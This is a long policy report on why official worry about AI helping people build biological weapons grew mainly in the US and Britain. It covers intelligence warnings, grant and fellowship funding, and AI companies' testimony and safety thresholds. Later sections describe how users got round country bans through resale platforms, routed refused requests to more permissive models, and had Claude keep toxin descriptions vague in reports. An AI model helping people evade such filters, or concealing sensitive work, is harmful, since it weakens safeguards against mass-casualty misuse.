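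The fear has not kept American institutions going either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House had removed all the staff from its pandemic preparedness office, which it revived only when Ebola spread in Africa that spring. The White House also closed a health security unit in the National Security Council. The Livermore workshop report similarly describes a national system that had clear direction two years earlier and was now moving "in an entirely different direction". A settled national fear is unlikely to explain American policy by itself if the country can keep warning about a threat while dismantling the offices that would deal with it.

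### MI5's warning

British intelligence has been more direct. On 13 October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, listed ways his officers had already seen terrorists use AI, such as to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He then discussed AI's potential to "change the stakes" on bioweapons. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he called this "not yet realised" but also the misuse case he would give the most weight.

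Answering questions afterwards, McCallum described two dangers. Unsophisticated people might gain abilities they now lack if the safeguards on AI models fail, and AI might also generate pathogens that nobody has seen before. On the first danger, he pointed out that many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons over the past 25 years and hadn't found them easy to get. This is roughly the critics' account of the history, but McCallum worries that AI could make such weapons easier to get.

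He gave no probability with his ranking, and he may have given the risk great weight because the consequences would be terrible, not because it was likely. The ranking also covered only the ways people might misuse AI, not all the threats to Britain. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reports that in the same speech he said MI5's caseload of threats from foreign states had quadrupled in a decade and called Russia "aggressor number one".

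The emphasis on biology may also be fairly new for MI5. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI*, which covered the previous year's speech, led with systems that might escape human control. But in October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had already published an analysis of AI's risks that he said included an assessment by the intelligence services, and he warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. The AI Safety Institute opened within days. In Britain, the public intelligence warning and the new institute came so close together that their order can't show which led to the other.

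McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, which he said would "separate the bluster from the realities". El Balad's Arabic report based on *Politico*'s coverage, *الاستخبارات البريطانية ستؤدي دورًا رئيسيًا في مواجهة تهديدات الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("British intelligence will play a leading role in confronting AI threats"), adds that the centre will draw on the AI Security Institute. One of the centre's purposes is to stop departments from issuing conflicting assessments. That should make British policy more coherent, but it could also make British opinion look more united than it is, because outsiders won't see the disagreements.

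Outsiders can't check any of this because the underlying intelligence is secret. The American agencies offer policymakers "additional information in a classified setting", which could include a detailed study of AI and pathogens, so silence in the public version is weak evidence that the agencies aren't worried. A public warning is also weak evidence that they have found something, because the secret evidence can be worse than the confident summary suggests, as it was with Iraq.

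The Livermore report raises the question of whether adversaries' intentions are "secrets or mysteries". A secret is a fact that someone is hiding and that a spy could in principle discover, while a mystery has no answer yet. An example of a mystery is whether a group that has never considered biology would try it once a chatbot offered to help. Britain and the United States have very capable intelligence services and share a great deal with each other, so they may know more secrets than other countries, but this gives them no advantage with mysteries.

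### Japan and Germany

Japan is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that frightening experience produces concern. Its army ran a biological weapons programme in occupied China, Unit 731, that killed thousands of people. Later, Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with money, laboratories and recruits with science degrees, tried to make botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, from 1990. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of its building in Tokyo, but it had used a harmless strain from an animal vaccine, and the main result was complaints from neighbours about the smell. The cult was more successful with sarin, a nerve agent, which it released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The subway attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

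The Japanese government responded within weeks with a law on chemical weapons, then tightened the rules for religious organisations, and in 1999 introduced a law that let officials keep the group under surveillance. These were sensible responses to a violent sect that had used nerve gas. American senators saw the same cult as a forerunner of biological terrorism. Japanese officials seem to have responded mainly to the attack that killed people, while the Americans were at least as interested in the cult's failed biological attack.

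Germany had a smaller scare and also handled it mainly as a crime. In June 2018, police in Cologne arrested a Tunisian man who had bought more than 3,000 castor beans and made a small amount of ricin, the poison they contain. He had planned to use it with a bomb. A tip from a foreign intelligence service, reportedly the CIA, had helped the police find him. In 2020 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Ricin doesn't spread from person to person, so the plot could not have caused an epidemic.

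Britain had its own ricin case in January 2003, when police raided a flat in Wood Green in north London and found castor beans and recipes. Ministers announced that officers had found traces of ricin, and Powell referred to the case at the United Nations a month later. Government scientists at Porton Down had by then established that there was no ricin in the flat, but the public didn't learn this until 2005. A jury convicted one man of conspiring to cause a public nuisance with poisons or explosives and acquitted his four co-defendants. Unlike the German plotter, the London one had no ricin, yet his case featured in an argument for war. This fits the framing explanation, because what officials already believed seems to have mattered more than what the police found.

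Japan and Germany didn't take the lead on AI-enabled biological risk, perhaps partly because neither had an equivalent of the Pasechnik and Alibek debriefings or of the American biodefence budget. Fewer of their officials had therefore spent their careers on mass-casualty biology when chatbots appeared. Germany's doubts about Curveball may also have added some caution, though that is speculation. But both countries also lack a frontier AI developer, which could explain the same result. The two cases count against the simple theory that any country with a bioterrorism scare will worry about AI, but they don't show whether an older fear of biological weapons or the presence of AI companies better explains where concern concentrated.

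In a 2009 article, *Governing insecurity*, the sociologists Filippa Lentzos and Nikolas Rose compared how France, Germany and Britain prepared for biological threats. They found three different approaches, which they called contingency planning, protection and resilience, so there was no single European view to contrast with an American one. Britain and the United States shared a defector's secrets and were both mistaken about Iraq, but they disagreed about the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain and other European governments had spent years trying to negotiate a system of inspections for the treaty, and the Bush administration rejected the proposed system in 2001.

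## What grant records show about biosecurity think tanks

Many of the outside experts who have warned about AI and biology in the United States worked at institutions that received money from one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Some critics conclude that the money created the concern. Open Philanthropy has listed its grants in a public database, so outsiders can at least check where the money went and when.

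### The funder and its reasons

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Its staff pick causes by asking how much is at stake, how little others are spending, and whether more money would help. This method can favour unlikely disasters with enormous death tolls over common diseases, especially if few other donors fund work on those disasters.

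Coefficient Giving's staff took up biosecurity about five years before COVID-19. *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* says they are most interested in risks from advanced technology, and it includes human extinction among the possible outcomes. Specialists call such events global catastrophic biological risks. In 2017, researchers at Johns Hopkins University published a working definition that requires a disaster to be sudden and too widespread for governments and companies together to control. Nearly every outbreak, and every bioterrorist attack so far, has fallen well short of that definition.

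Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund has made over 140 grants worth more than $260 million. That is about 5% of the funder's grants by number, based on 2,714 entries copied from its records by Longterm Wiki, a reference website. The pace of giving has since risen sharply. In a 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving said it expected to give more than $100 million that year, and the first danger it named was that AI could help people seeking new biological weapons.

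This surge came about three years after the first official warnings, so it can't have caused them. If philanthropy created the concern, the earlier grants must have done it.

### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy's database gives each grant's title, recipient, subject, amount and date. DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, which describes the database's format, shows no column for country, so the table sorts grants by where each recipient is based. It covers the 24 latest biosecurity grants in a 2025 copy of the list. It leaves out Global Shield, an advocacy group whose $2.3 million in funding Open Philanthropy files under AI risk.

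| Period | United States | Britain | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2023 | $2.4 million | $2.3 million | none |
| 2024 | $12.7 million | $5.2 million | none |
| January to March 2025 | $8.7 million | none | $0.8 million |
| Total | $23.9 million (74%) | $7.5 million (23%) | $0.8 million (2%) |

About 98% of the grant money went to the United States and Britain, the two countries where official concern is greatest. This is what we would expect if the grants caused the concern, but almost any other explanation would predict it too. For example, an American funder looking for people who already worked on catastrophic biology would find most of them in the United States, and would find British candidates easier to assess than Japanese ones.

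The British figure also overstates how much went to policy. Exscientia, a drug company in Oxford, received $2.3 million of the total to develop an antiviral treatment. Most of the rest went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank on extreme risks. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support* records £4 million over three years, plus a promise to match up to £3 million that the centre raised elsewhere.

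Covering a longer period requires looking at individual grants. The next table combines entries from Open Philanthropy's database with award dates from Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"* and adds older grants to well-known American institutions.

| Country | Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2016 | Stanford University, for Megan Palmer's research | $643,415 |
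| United States | 2017 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $16 million |
| United States | 2017 | Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense | $500,000 |
| United States | 2018 | Nuclear Threat Initiative | $1,904,942 |
| United States | 2019 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $19.5 million |
| United States | 2023 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $10 million |
| United States | 2024 | Council on Strategic Risks | $6,530,000 |
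| United States | 2024 | SecureBio, general support | $4,000,000 |
| United States | 2025 | Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | $4,600,000 |
| United States | 2025 | SecureBio, detecting outbreaks | $3,430,000 |
| Britain | 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $5,119,246 |
| Britain | 2024 | Wilton Park | $43,484 |
| South Africa | 2025 | University of Pretoria | $754,525 |

The three Johns Hopkins grants total $45.5 million, over a sixth of everything the fund has given. Among the 24 recent grants, about half the money went to three policy groups: the Council on Strategic Risks, the Bipartisan Commission and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The rest paid for projects including antiviral drugs, wastewater monitoring and a study of far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that may kill germs in occupied rooms.

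None of the 24 titles mentions AI. This is weak evidence that the grants didn't fund AI work, because a think tank can spend general support on AI, and the funder lists the British centre under both biosecurity and AI. Still, most of these projects would make sense without chatbots.

None of the 24 recipients is in Geneva either, although the members of the Biological Weapons Convention meet there. The recipients' addresses don't show which grants paid for work on the treaty, because that money went through organisations elsewhere. Good Ventures lists about $47,700 for a retreat where senior officials and diplomats prepared for the treaty's ninth review conference. The recipient was Wilton Park, a conference organiser that belongs to the British Foreign Office, so an American philanthropist was paying a British government agency to host diplomats. Open Philanthropy also gave $300,000 to the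 foundation behind iGEM, the student competition in synthetic biology, to study how to verify that countries are obeying the treaty. The addresses also don't show that NTI, another recipient, launched an organisation in Geneva in 2024 to promote synthesis screening.

### From grants to policy

Some grants openly funded advocacy. The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (later the Bipartisan Commission), a group of former American politicians and officials, called in 2015 for a national biodefence strategy, and Congress required one the next year. Longterm Wiki's *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense — General Support (2017)* reproduces the funder's stated purpose for its third grant, which was to let the panel continue its "advocacy for biodefense policy improvements". Georgetown University's Center for Global Health Science and Security, then a team of four experts and some support staff,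 received $3.5 million for research aimed at American and international policy.

Meetings cost much less. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University Biosecurity Workshop* records $198,000 for a workshop that congressional staff attended. Few members of Congress know much biology, so a staff member who has spent two days with specialists may become the person others in the office ask about the subject.

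The most disputed route is the paid fellowship. In 2022 Open Philanthropy spent $2,869,940 on a group of technology policy fellows, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. Open Philanthropy's staff chose applicants interested in AI or biosecurity, arranged training and mentors, and helped each fellow find a host in Washington, which could be a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. The host got a full-time employee whose salary someone else paid. Placements usually last 6 or 12 months, with a possible second term, according to Coefficient Giving's *Technology Policy Fellowship*. One of the 2022 fellows went to the Pentagon's policy office and another to the health department, while others joined Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment.

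Open Philanthropy no longer runs the programme. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which it helped to start, does similar work on a larger scale. According to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, the institute received a 2023 grant of $11.8 million from Good Ventures and has placed more than 150 people, over 90% of whom went on to full-time jobs in policy or government. These figures cover AI and other technologies as well as biology, and nobody seems to have published how many fellows worked on biological weapons.

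*Politico* made the arrangement widely known in October 2023. Its reporter Brendan Bordelon found Horizon fellows in the departments of defence, homeland security and state, and on the staffs of two congressional committees important to AI law. Critics told him the fellows' backers were steering Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. Horizon denied giving its fellows a policy agenda. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

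Stretton's objection is reasonable, but it would also apply to many other organizations in Washington. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress as fellows since 1973, often with outside sponsors, and large technology companies have paid for some recent fellows. Horizon is unusual mainly because so much of its money came from one funder with firm views about which risks matter most.

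People can also gain influence through their careers, without a fellowship. Jason Matheny once ran the American intelligence agencies' research fund. In 2019 he founded CSET at Georgetown with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. He then worked in the Biden White House and became head of RAND in 2022. He also sat for a time on Horizon's advisory board. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. That October, the Washington Examiner reports, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week".

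That action was the executive order on AI. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Republicans alleged that RAND had "an outsized role" in drafting it, especially its fourth section, which contained the biological provisions. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is partisan and also complains about "woke" safety standards, but Matheny's own remark supports the weaker claim that RAND, which had Open Philanthropy funding at the time, helped with the order.

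That doesn't show that the money gave RAND its access to policymakers. RAND has advised the American government since the 1940s, and federal agencies are its largest customers. Matheny knew White House officials because he had recently worked there as one. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown academic who advised the Biden White House on AI, gives a similar defence in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. He says he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff, and that both Biden and Trump used the same law to bring in AI experts.

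### SecureBio and money from AI companies

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, co-founded SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One part of it builds systems to detect outbreaks early, and another tests AI models for dangerous biological knowledge. SecureBio depends on more than one kind of funder. Open Philanthropy has given it at least $9.4 million in four grants and has separately supported Esvelt's research group at MIT.

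AI developers usually pay SecureBio to test their models. OpenAI, for example, paid for its tests of GPT-5.5 in 2026. That year the OpenAI Foundation also gave SecureBio's detection side $17.2 million, nearly twice the total of those four Open Philanthropy grants. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's business and has almost the same board, so SecureBio now receives a lot of money from an organisation closely tied to a company whose models it tests.

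SecureBio keeps separate managers and budgets for its two halves, and the grant gives OpenAI no formal say over what the testers publish. The testers also published serious criticisms of GPT-5.5's safeguards while the grant was still undecided, which is a better reason for confidence in their independence. But one episode can't rule out their reports gradually becoming less critical, and payment for the tests themselves is a more direct conflict of interest than a grant to the other half of the organisation.

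These funders probably want different things. A philanthropist who wants to prevent catastrophe may be more inclined to support people who find danger. A company paying for a test of its own model would presumably like a reassuring result, although it may not mind customers hearing that the model is good at biology. A reader therefore can't tell from who paid SecureBio which way its results are likely to lean.

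### Did one funder narrow the field?

A funder can shape a small field without asking anyone to change a conclusion. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity Funding for Individuals Work and Study Support* records about $540,000 for people's work and study, and another grant gave one person $125,000 to plan a possible new organisation for legal research on biosecurity. People who think engineered pandemics are the great danger of the century have an obvious place to apply for such money, while those who think the danger is small, or who want to study food poisoning by disgruntled employees, have less reason to apply and probably a lower chance of success. After ten years of such funding, the specialists whom a government can consult may worry more than biologists in general, even if they are all honest.

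NTI and the Johns Hopkins centre both adopted the funder's vocabulary for part of their work. NTI's 2018 grant was for "Projects to Reduce Global Catastrophic Biological Risks", and the Johns Hopkins definition appeared in the same year as the centre's $16 million grant. Neither fact shows that anyone changed their mind to get money.

In November 2023, a pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn, criticized the biological evidence cited in a policy paper that argued against releasing powerful AI models openly. 1a3orn concluded that, apart from statements by Anthropic that outsiders couldn't verify, the citations mostly led back to one student exercise, run by Esvelt's group at MIT, that had no comparison group. 1a3orn added that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all of the weak papers, and accused it of paying for research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts were.

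The criticism of the evidence was fair at the time, because a government that took five papers for five independent findings would have been badly misled. The funding explanation also has some support, since Esvelt and Sandbrink produced two of the earliest papers on chatbots and biological weapons, and both researchers had received money from Open Philanthropy.

But the accusation that the research always reaches the same conclusion is wrong. In January 2024, after its large grant, RAND published a controlled exercise in which teams planning a biological attack with a chatbot did no better than teams with only the internet. Batalis wrote her fairly sceptical explainer at CSET, which exists because of Open Philanthropy. If the funder was buying alarm, it bought some from people who didn't supply it. (Sceptics have employers too, and for some of Peppin's co-authors these were Mistral and Cohere.)

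Critics also suspect a profit motive. Moskovitz held a stake in Anthropic that had reportedly grown to about $500 million, and in 2025 he moved it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The Republicans argued in their letter that the executive order protected established AI companies, which can afford to comply with rules that might put a small competitor out of business. Such rules could well have that effect. But profit is a weak explanation for the concern about biology, because Open Philanthropy was funding work on pandemics years before Anthropic existed.

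### Who was there first

The usual reply to the critics is that Open Philanthropy entered a field that others had built. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, founded the Johns Hopkins centre in 1998. NTI opened in 2001, and the Blue Ribbon panel began in 2014. That year Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, co-founded a group to warn about risky experiments on pathogens. Good Ventures lists a later grant of $315,000 for his work, so his views were already public when he received the funding. He was worried mainly about laboratory accidents, which are a different problem from terrorists using chatbots.

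The British government published its first biological security strategy in 2018, before the Centre for Long-Term Resilience opened in 2019. The centre therefore can't have given ministers the idea of having a strategy, though it may have influenced later versions.

These dates are weaker evidence against the broader claim that philanthropy created the field. NTI began with a $250 million pledge from Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation supported biosecurity work through the 2000s. Wealthy Americans were funding work on biological attacks before Moskovitz had founded any organization. The older institutions are therefore evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy started the concern, but they don't show whether private money in general made the United States different from, say, Germany.

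Worst-case thinking also predates Open Philanthropy. In June 2001 the Johns Hopkins centre and its partners ran an exercise called Dark Winter, in which former officials, with Sam Nunn playing the president, had to respond to a smallpox attack on American cities. By the end, the scenario projected that up to three million people would catch the disease and a million would die. In 2018 the same centre ran Clade X with Open Philanthropy's money. In that exercise, an extremist group released an engineered virus that killed 150 million people worldwide.

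These two exercises are about the closest the record comes to a before-and-after comparison. The centre was running simulated catastrophes for officials long before it received Open Philanthropy's money. The later exercise, held after the funding began, imagined a far larger catastrophe that depended on genetic engineering. The change fits the funder's interests fairly well, but genetic engineering had also advanced a great deal in the 17 years between the exercises, and two exercises are a small sample.

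The other common reply is that governments spend far more. The $5.6 billion that Congress set aside for biodefence drugs and vaccines in 2004 is more than 20 times what Open Philanthropy has given to biosecurity in total. In Britain, the government's £165 million AI biosecurity initiative is about 40 times the £4 million grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

This comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because governments spend most of their biosecurity money on medicines, buildings and scientists, and very little on independent people who write about what policy should be. That field is small enough that a few million dollars a year can pay for a large share of its specialists, and $198,000 can bring together a roomful of congressional staff. Private money may therefore explain why so many of the specialists who were free to speak in public were thinking about the worst cases,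 and why some of them turned to AI so quickly.

### What would have happened without the grants

Grant records can't show what the recipients would have said without the money. Esvelt had publicly expressed concern about the misuse of biology well before SecureBio existed, so he might have run his exercise with students anyway. Without funding, Sandbrink might have written the same paper a year later, or become a doctor and written nothing. The records also cover only one funder and leave out contracts from AI companies and gifts from their employees.

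Officials could evidently be either sceptical or worried without funding from Open Philanthropy. The American commission on biotechnology, which Congress created and paid for, was sceptical about chatbots in January 2024. The head of MI5, who presumably doesn't rely on Open Philanthropy's grants either, was worried in October 2026. The two judgements may not conflict, because AI models improved a great deal between those dates.

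A better test would compare what grant recipients and similar applicants who narrowly missed out published over the next few years. If the unsuccessful applicants warned about AI and biology just as often, the grants mostly went to people who were already concerned. If they moved to other subjects, the grants sustained the concern, at least among specialists. Coefficient Giving knows who the unsuccessful applicants were, but its public database lists only recipients.

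## What AI developers' own documents show

Like private grant-makers, a few AI companies paid for research on AI and biological weapons. The companies' research was about their own products. If concern arises wherever there are AI companies, officials in Washington and London should have heard from developers before they acted, and officials in Paris, Ottawa and Beijing should have heard something similar from developers in their own countries.

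### Amodei's warning in 2023

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the San Francisco AI company Anthropic, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) grouped AI's risks by how soon they might arrive. It described bias and misinformation as already present, and threats to humanity as a whole as distant and hard to make policy about. Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on the next two to three years, when people might misuse AI to cause "large-scale destruction, particularly in the domain of biology".

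Anthropic had spent six months studying the question with biosecurity specialists, including Gryphon Scientific, which Casagrande then ran. They examined whether a chatbot could supply the steps in causing biological harm that require expertise a person can't get from Google or a textbook. Amodei reported that the chatbots of the day could supply some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". Extending the trend, he saw a substantial risk that AI could supply all the missing steps within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

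The senators had no way to check this claim. Amodei kept the findings vague, which is sensible with this subject, but he also gave no test scores and no comparison with people who lacked a chatbot. He offered any senator a private briefing and said that the American officials Anthropic had already briefed all found the results disquieting.

The White House issued its executive order three months after Amodei's warning, which fits the idea that AI companies drove the concern. But Amodei noted that Jason Matheny of RAND had raised similar concerns in the Senate that March. Officials heard much the same warning from a company and a think tank within a few months, so the dates can't show which mattered more.

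Amodei also proposed tighter control of the supply of AI chips, compulsory safety tests before release that prioritized national security risks, and public funding for the science of testing, with NIST in charge. The US government put its testing institute inside NIST that autumn, though a measurement agency was an obvious place for it anyway.

### Thresholds and precautions

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It later described the policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company would have to add stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough, for example at biology that could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023, and London-based Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

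Both American companies activated stricter safeguards in 2025 without having shown that they were necessary. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It added filters that watch requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it paid outsiders to look for ways around the filters. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. One of these limits how fast data can leave the company's computers. Because a model's files are very large, the limit would make copying them slow and give the company a better chance of noticing a theft.

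OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the product's safety report, defines "High" biological capability as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the safeguards for that level. OpenAI soon took the same precaution with GPT-5.

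Companies rated their models "High" for biology when their tests no longer reassured them that the models were safe. An official could easily misread this rating as a finding that a model is dangerous. The companies' doubts are a reasonable ground for caution, but a more cautious company will have them sooner about the same model, so the ratings partly measure the companies' attitudes.

The judgement also depends on which user the company has in mind. In September 2026 Anthropic said tests had clearly shown that Opus 4 was well below the point where it could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The 2025 safeguards mostly concerned novices and known weapons, so both statements can be true.

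### Known and novel weapons

By 2026 Anthropic had made this distinction part of its policy, and in its system cards it assessed new models against two thresholds. *CB Threat Models*, a short guide to the policy, describes the first, CB-1, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold, partly because the model gave specific information that saved even experts a lot of time. That reason fits the threshold somewhat poorly, since CB-1 is about people who aren't experts.

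The second threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic changed its wording in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version covered helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources, while the new one requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, because a model could help a competent team a great deal without being able to replace such specialists. Anthropic both sets the threshold and decides whether its models have crossed it.

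The head of MI5 made nearly the same distinction in his October 2026 speech. He may have taken it from the companies, or from the AI Security Institute, which works closely with them. But Sandbrink had made a similar distinction in 2023, and it's a fairly natural one.

The safeguards also became more restrictive. When a filter detects a restricted biological request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's system passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable at biology. Anthropic defended this trade-off by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic. The company has sometimes fallen short of its own rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's admission that a setting had disabled both blocking and logging, though the company's review found no clearly concerning misuse.

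### The letter of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make synthesis screening compulsory. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter, according to Quartz (2026). Dean Ball, who also signed, had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which also called for stricter screening.

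*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) states that AI now beats virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, but that the evidence about the present threat is "genuinely mixed". Its signatories saw a real possibility that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors. They also said that support for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI.

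A signature is weak evidence of concern about AI. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, signed alongside Amodei. Drew Endy also signed. According to a Greek summary on enikos.gr, he told the New York Times that September that chatbots such as Claude had so far had a fairly limited effect on biological risk.

The AI companies were also asking Congress to regulate a different industry. Companies that sell DNA, or machines for making it, would have to check orders and customers and keep records, while AI developers would have no new duties. Still, executives of several DNA companies signed too. Many of the larger DNA companies already pay for screening voluntarily, so a law would impose the same cost on competitors that don't.

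Nobody from Mistral, Cohere or a Chinese developer signed the letter. This is only limited evidence that they are less concerned, because two American think tanks organised the letter, which was about American law.

### Five cases from blocked countries

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes five cases of people using Claude in ways the company thought could support the development of biological weapons. In all five, the users had got around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries.

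- A platform that resold access to dozens of life scientists sent Claude a grant application for work to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the request.
- One researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this person to Anthropic's weakest models.
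- A customer of another reseller had Opus 5 write a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, and the filters allowed it.
- Another researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for improving them. The goal was new medicines such as painkillers, but some of the molecules could paralyse.
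- The last case was a researcher who redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep their descriptions vague in progress reports.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, scientists working for governments the company doesn't trust went to some trouble to get American AI for sensitive research. The operators of the first platform returned within days of a ban. They also built a system that sent requests to other companies' more permissive models when Claude would refuse them.

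Anthropic did not establish that anyone was making a weapon. It said that the users were working scientists, that it was not claiming they meant harm, and that the cases were not evidence that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* made this less clear by reporting that the cases "provide evidence of capability", a phrase Anthropic had used about its tests of models, not about these users.

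The cases also don't establish uplift, since nobody compared the scientists' work with what they could have done without Claude. Anthropic described Claude's help in the bird flu case as mainly clerical. Writing a grant application in an hour saves time, but the scientist still needs the money, a high-containment laboratory and the skill to do the experiments.

The concealment is also hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* notes that Anthropic blocks access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others. A scientist in one of those countries has to hide her location to use Claude for any purpose, including work on a cure. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

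Anthropic replies that an innocent appearance proves little, because most scientists in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat didn't know they were working on weapons. This is true, and it's a good reason to keep watching. But the argument would apply to almost any sensitive research in a country the observer already distrusts, so it doesn't help identify which projects are dangerous.

Anthropic named no countries in the biological cases, but some readers did. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official now at the Council on Strategic Risks, called for denying such models to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea. Concern had shifted somewhat from the amateurs with chatbots who featured in the warnings of 2023 back towards secret state programmes, an older American and British worry.

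### What a nearby government gets

Before a company releases a model, outsiders can test it only with the company's permission. The company can also test versions that outsiders never see. OpenAI, for example, trains "helpful-only" versions for its biological tests, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Outsiders testing only the public product may get a refusal and not find out what the model could have answered.

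Companies give some of this access to governments they trust. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar agreements with the American institute in August 2024. Anthropic also shared its findings on the chikungunya platform in May 2026 with government authorities. It argues that AI providers will increasingly see threats that governments can't.

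Britain got this access even though two of the three companies are in San Francisco. Having a government that developers wanted to work with mattered more than having a developer in the country. Other governments could in principle make the same agreement, although a company would probably want to know that they had competent testers and could keep secrets.

Distance matters much less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all released models this way. A biologist in Brazil could test them, remove their safeguards and publish the results without permission from anyone in France or China.

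People who move between government and AI companies also carry information. Matt Clifford, who now leads international affairs at Anthropic, was the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit and later the prime minister's AI adviser. When Britain announced its AI Biosecurity Lab, with Anthropic among the backers, Reid quoted Clifford applauding the government's foresight. Sunak, who opened the AI Safety Institute, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. Geoffrey Irving moved from Google DeepMind to the institute, where he became chief scientist.

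These moves between AI companies and government have an innocent explanation, since few people understand both advanced AI and government. An institute that refused to hire from the companies would struggle to find anyone who had trained a large model. But the moves also make officials and companies likely to share a view of which risks matter, and an official may hope to work for a company whose warnings he is assessing. The public record shows who moved but doesn't establish whether moving changed anyone's judgement.

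### The charge of self-interest

Critics make two accusations against the companies. The milder one is that they warn a model might help to build a weapon in order to advertise how clever it is. Tom's Hardware compared companies' announcements about how smart their products are to elevator music, and a virus researcher writing in War on the Rocks noted that some people dismiss insiders' warnings as "a hoax or marketing stunt".

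Critics also accuse the companies of wanting rules that would hurt their competitors. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes a continuing argument that AI leaders stir up fear to get regulation that suits them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that a California law the company had supported exempted developers with revenue under $500 million from its strictest requirements.

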